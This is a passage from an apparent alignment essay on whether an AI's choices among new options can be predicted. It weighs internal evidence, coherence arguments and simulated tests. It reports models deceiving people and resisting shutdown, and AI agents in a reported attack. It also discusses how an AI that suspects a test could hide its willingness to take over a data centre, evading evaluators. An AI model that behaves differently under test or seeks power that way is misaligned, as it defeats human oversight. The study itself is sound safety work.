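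Rajcic and Søgaard propose something close to this. They recommend putting agents in realistic simulations and watching how their behaviour develops, without assuming that it comes from an internal goal. They also mention an argument against simulations that they find convincing, which is that people keep changing how they use AI agents, so a simulation that stays relevant would have to predict future uses. The problem of new options therefore remains even without assuming a goal.

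### What would evidence from inside the network look like?

All three objections are compatible with the middle position that a policy's internal structure determines what it would do with new options, while its past behaviour is only evidence of that structure. This is trivially true of a fixed network, because its weights and input together determine its output. It becomes useful only if researchers can find a part of the network they understand well enough to predict choices the network has not yet made.

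Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a goal can be read from a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its raw numbers. Neither a linear nor a non-linear classifier did better than chance. They conclude that the same goal can take so many internal forms that most pairs of goals cannot be told apart.

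We seem to learn more from this result about these classifiers than about internal evidence in general. A network's parameters determine how it classifies every possible input, so if the two tasks require different classifications, the parameters must contain that difference. Sorting points into two classes is also a limited model of pursuing a goal. The experiment is still a useful warning that a tool can miss information that is present.

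Work on real mice raises another difficulty. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. They cite a study by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain activity that tracked a mouse's progress through a task. A policy that worked this way might ignore a lever that delivered cheese at once, because the lever would skip the steps that organise its behaviour. A researcher who had searched the network for a representation of cheese would have expected the policy to use the lever.

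To support the middle position, researchers would need to do the following:

1. Identify a part of the network that seems to rate options, using only familiar inputs.
2. Edit that part and check that the network's choices change as expected.
3. Publish predictions for a kind of option the policy has never had, before running it.
4. Show that the predictions beat those of someone who has seen only the policy's past behaviour.

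Mini and colleagues came closest to the second step when they moved the mouse by editing its cheese channels. The third step matters most for new options, since a part that controls choices between corridors may play no role in a choice about a lever. Carlsmith adds that very capable systems may think in concepts that people can't understand, in which case even the first step could fail.

### Familiar features in new combinations

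A tester can learn more without offering the new option if that option combines features the policy already knows, as a sweetener mostly does. On the invented savannah, before sucralose existed, a tester could have offered a choice between a starchy root with 5 units of energy and no sweetness and a berry with 2 units of each. Somebody who took the berry, giving up energy for sweetness, would probably like sucralose too.

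Yudkowsky uses ice cream to argue that such predictions fail. Aliens who knew that human taste had evolved to seek out energy might expect people to want bear fat with honey and salt flakes. *And it was surprisingly good* (2025) describes somebody trying this mixture and liking it. This was only one informal tasting, but it suggests that the aliens would have predicted human taste fairly well from fat, sugar and salt alone. They would still have missed whatever freezing adds, because no food in their evidence was frozen.

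Results from trained agents are similarly mixed. Brown and Young found stable rankings in 2026, which suggests that familiar features can predict choices between new combinations. But nobody may have listed the relevant features, as with the agents that detected a yellow line by its brightness in the image's green channel.

Carlsmith argued in 2025 that language models already behave reasonably well on inputs somewhat unlike their training, even if their motives are strange. He compares picking an option that is compatible with instructions to picking out a picture that contains a cat. Image classifiers make odd mistakes on pictures designed to fool them, but they are reliable enough for ordinary use, and he thinks an AI that follows instructions might be too.

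The risk from mistaken approvals depends on how the system chooses among the plans it approves. Suppose an AI approves a million plans, of which 1,000 are harmful. If it picks an approved plan at random, it picks a harmful one once in a thousand times. If it picks the most profitable plan, and the harmful plans are more profitable because they skip expensive precautions, it picks a harmful one every time, even though its judgement is equally accurate in both cases. Carlsmith discusses a related problem, the "nearest unblocked neighbor", in which an AI that won't lie finds a way to take power without lying. The more new options a system can search through, the less reassuring a low average error rate is.

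### Does capability bring coherence?

It would be easier to predict how capable systems would use new options if they became more coherent, meaning that they pursued one consistent set of preferences. Amin and Singh showed that if an agent has one fixed reward, a few well-chosen experiments are enough to predict its choices in any environment with the same states. But an AI that coherently wanted something its designers didn't would also pursue it through every new option it got, so failing to identify its goal would be more dangerous.

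Yudkowsky expects powerful systems to be coherent because incoherence wastes resources. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny to swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with A, it will swap A for C, C for B and B for A, and end up with A again and three pennies fewer. On this argument, a powerful system would not let this happen.

Carlsmith doubts that we can learn much about real systems from this. Saving three pennies may matter less to an agent's success than many other skills, so the pressure to remove the inconsistency could be weak. An agent can also have consistent preferences at each moment without pursuing the same outcome over time. For instance, it might refuse to tell a lie now even if that leads it to tell five lies later. Carlsmith hopes that AIs will follow instructions in this way, judging each action as it comes rather than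 trying to maximise their obedience over the years. He accepts that people will also want AIs to pursue distant results, such as making money over a decade, and that such aims will put pressure on any rule that gets in the way.

The recent evidence doesn't settle whether consistency grows as systems improve. Carlsmith judged in 2025 that when current models deceived people or resisted shutdown, they mostly did so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing the task, or while shifting between recognisable personas. He had not seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue for a strange long-term goal of its own. Nearly all of the agents that METR sampled from the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 shared a motive, but they also shared a test and a message board, so the shared motive could reflect their circumstances as easily as a stable preference. Brown and Young's maze agents were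 small, so some consistency evidently doesn't require much capability.

### Simulated options and real ones

If an option is too dangerous to offer, a tester can simulate it. In the data-centre example, a convincing simulation with a 99 per cent chance of success would separate the two AIs. But it has to be very convincing. Suppose the AI with the weaker aversion thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the option is a trap in which it would certainly fail. Its estimated chance of success falls to $0.7 \times 0.99$, or about 69 per cent. That is just below its 70 per cent threshold, so it refuses, and the tester can't tell it from the safer AI.

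An offer of enormous power is hard to make believable, so evaluation awareness does the most harm to the most important tests. Rajcic and Søgaard raise the same problem for studies that find AI agents departing from their instructions in artificial scenarios. They say such studies have high *link uncertainty*, a term from the philosopher Emily Sullivan, meaning that it is unclear how often the behaviour would arise in real use and whether it would cause harm there.

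The Hugging Face attack showed that knowing about a test doesn't always make an AI hold back. But there was no matching run against a simulated company, so we can't tell from the incident whether an AI would make the same choices when its options are simulated as when they are real.

Testers could make that comparison at low stakes by giving one copy of an AI a small real budget that it has no permission to spend, giving another copy a simulated one, and checking whether the two copies spend the money equally often. Carlsmith recommends studying steps of this kind among safe inputs, where researchers can be wrong and try again. If real and simulated choices agreed for many kinds of harmless option, including kinds left out of training, an AI's behaviour in a simulated data centre would be better evidence of its behaviour in a real one. Testers would still be extrapolating, because an AI has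 less reason to be careful about a budget of ten pounds than about its one chance to take over a data centre.
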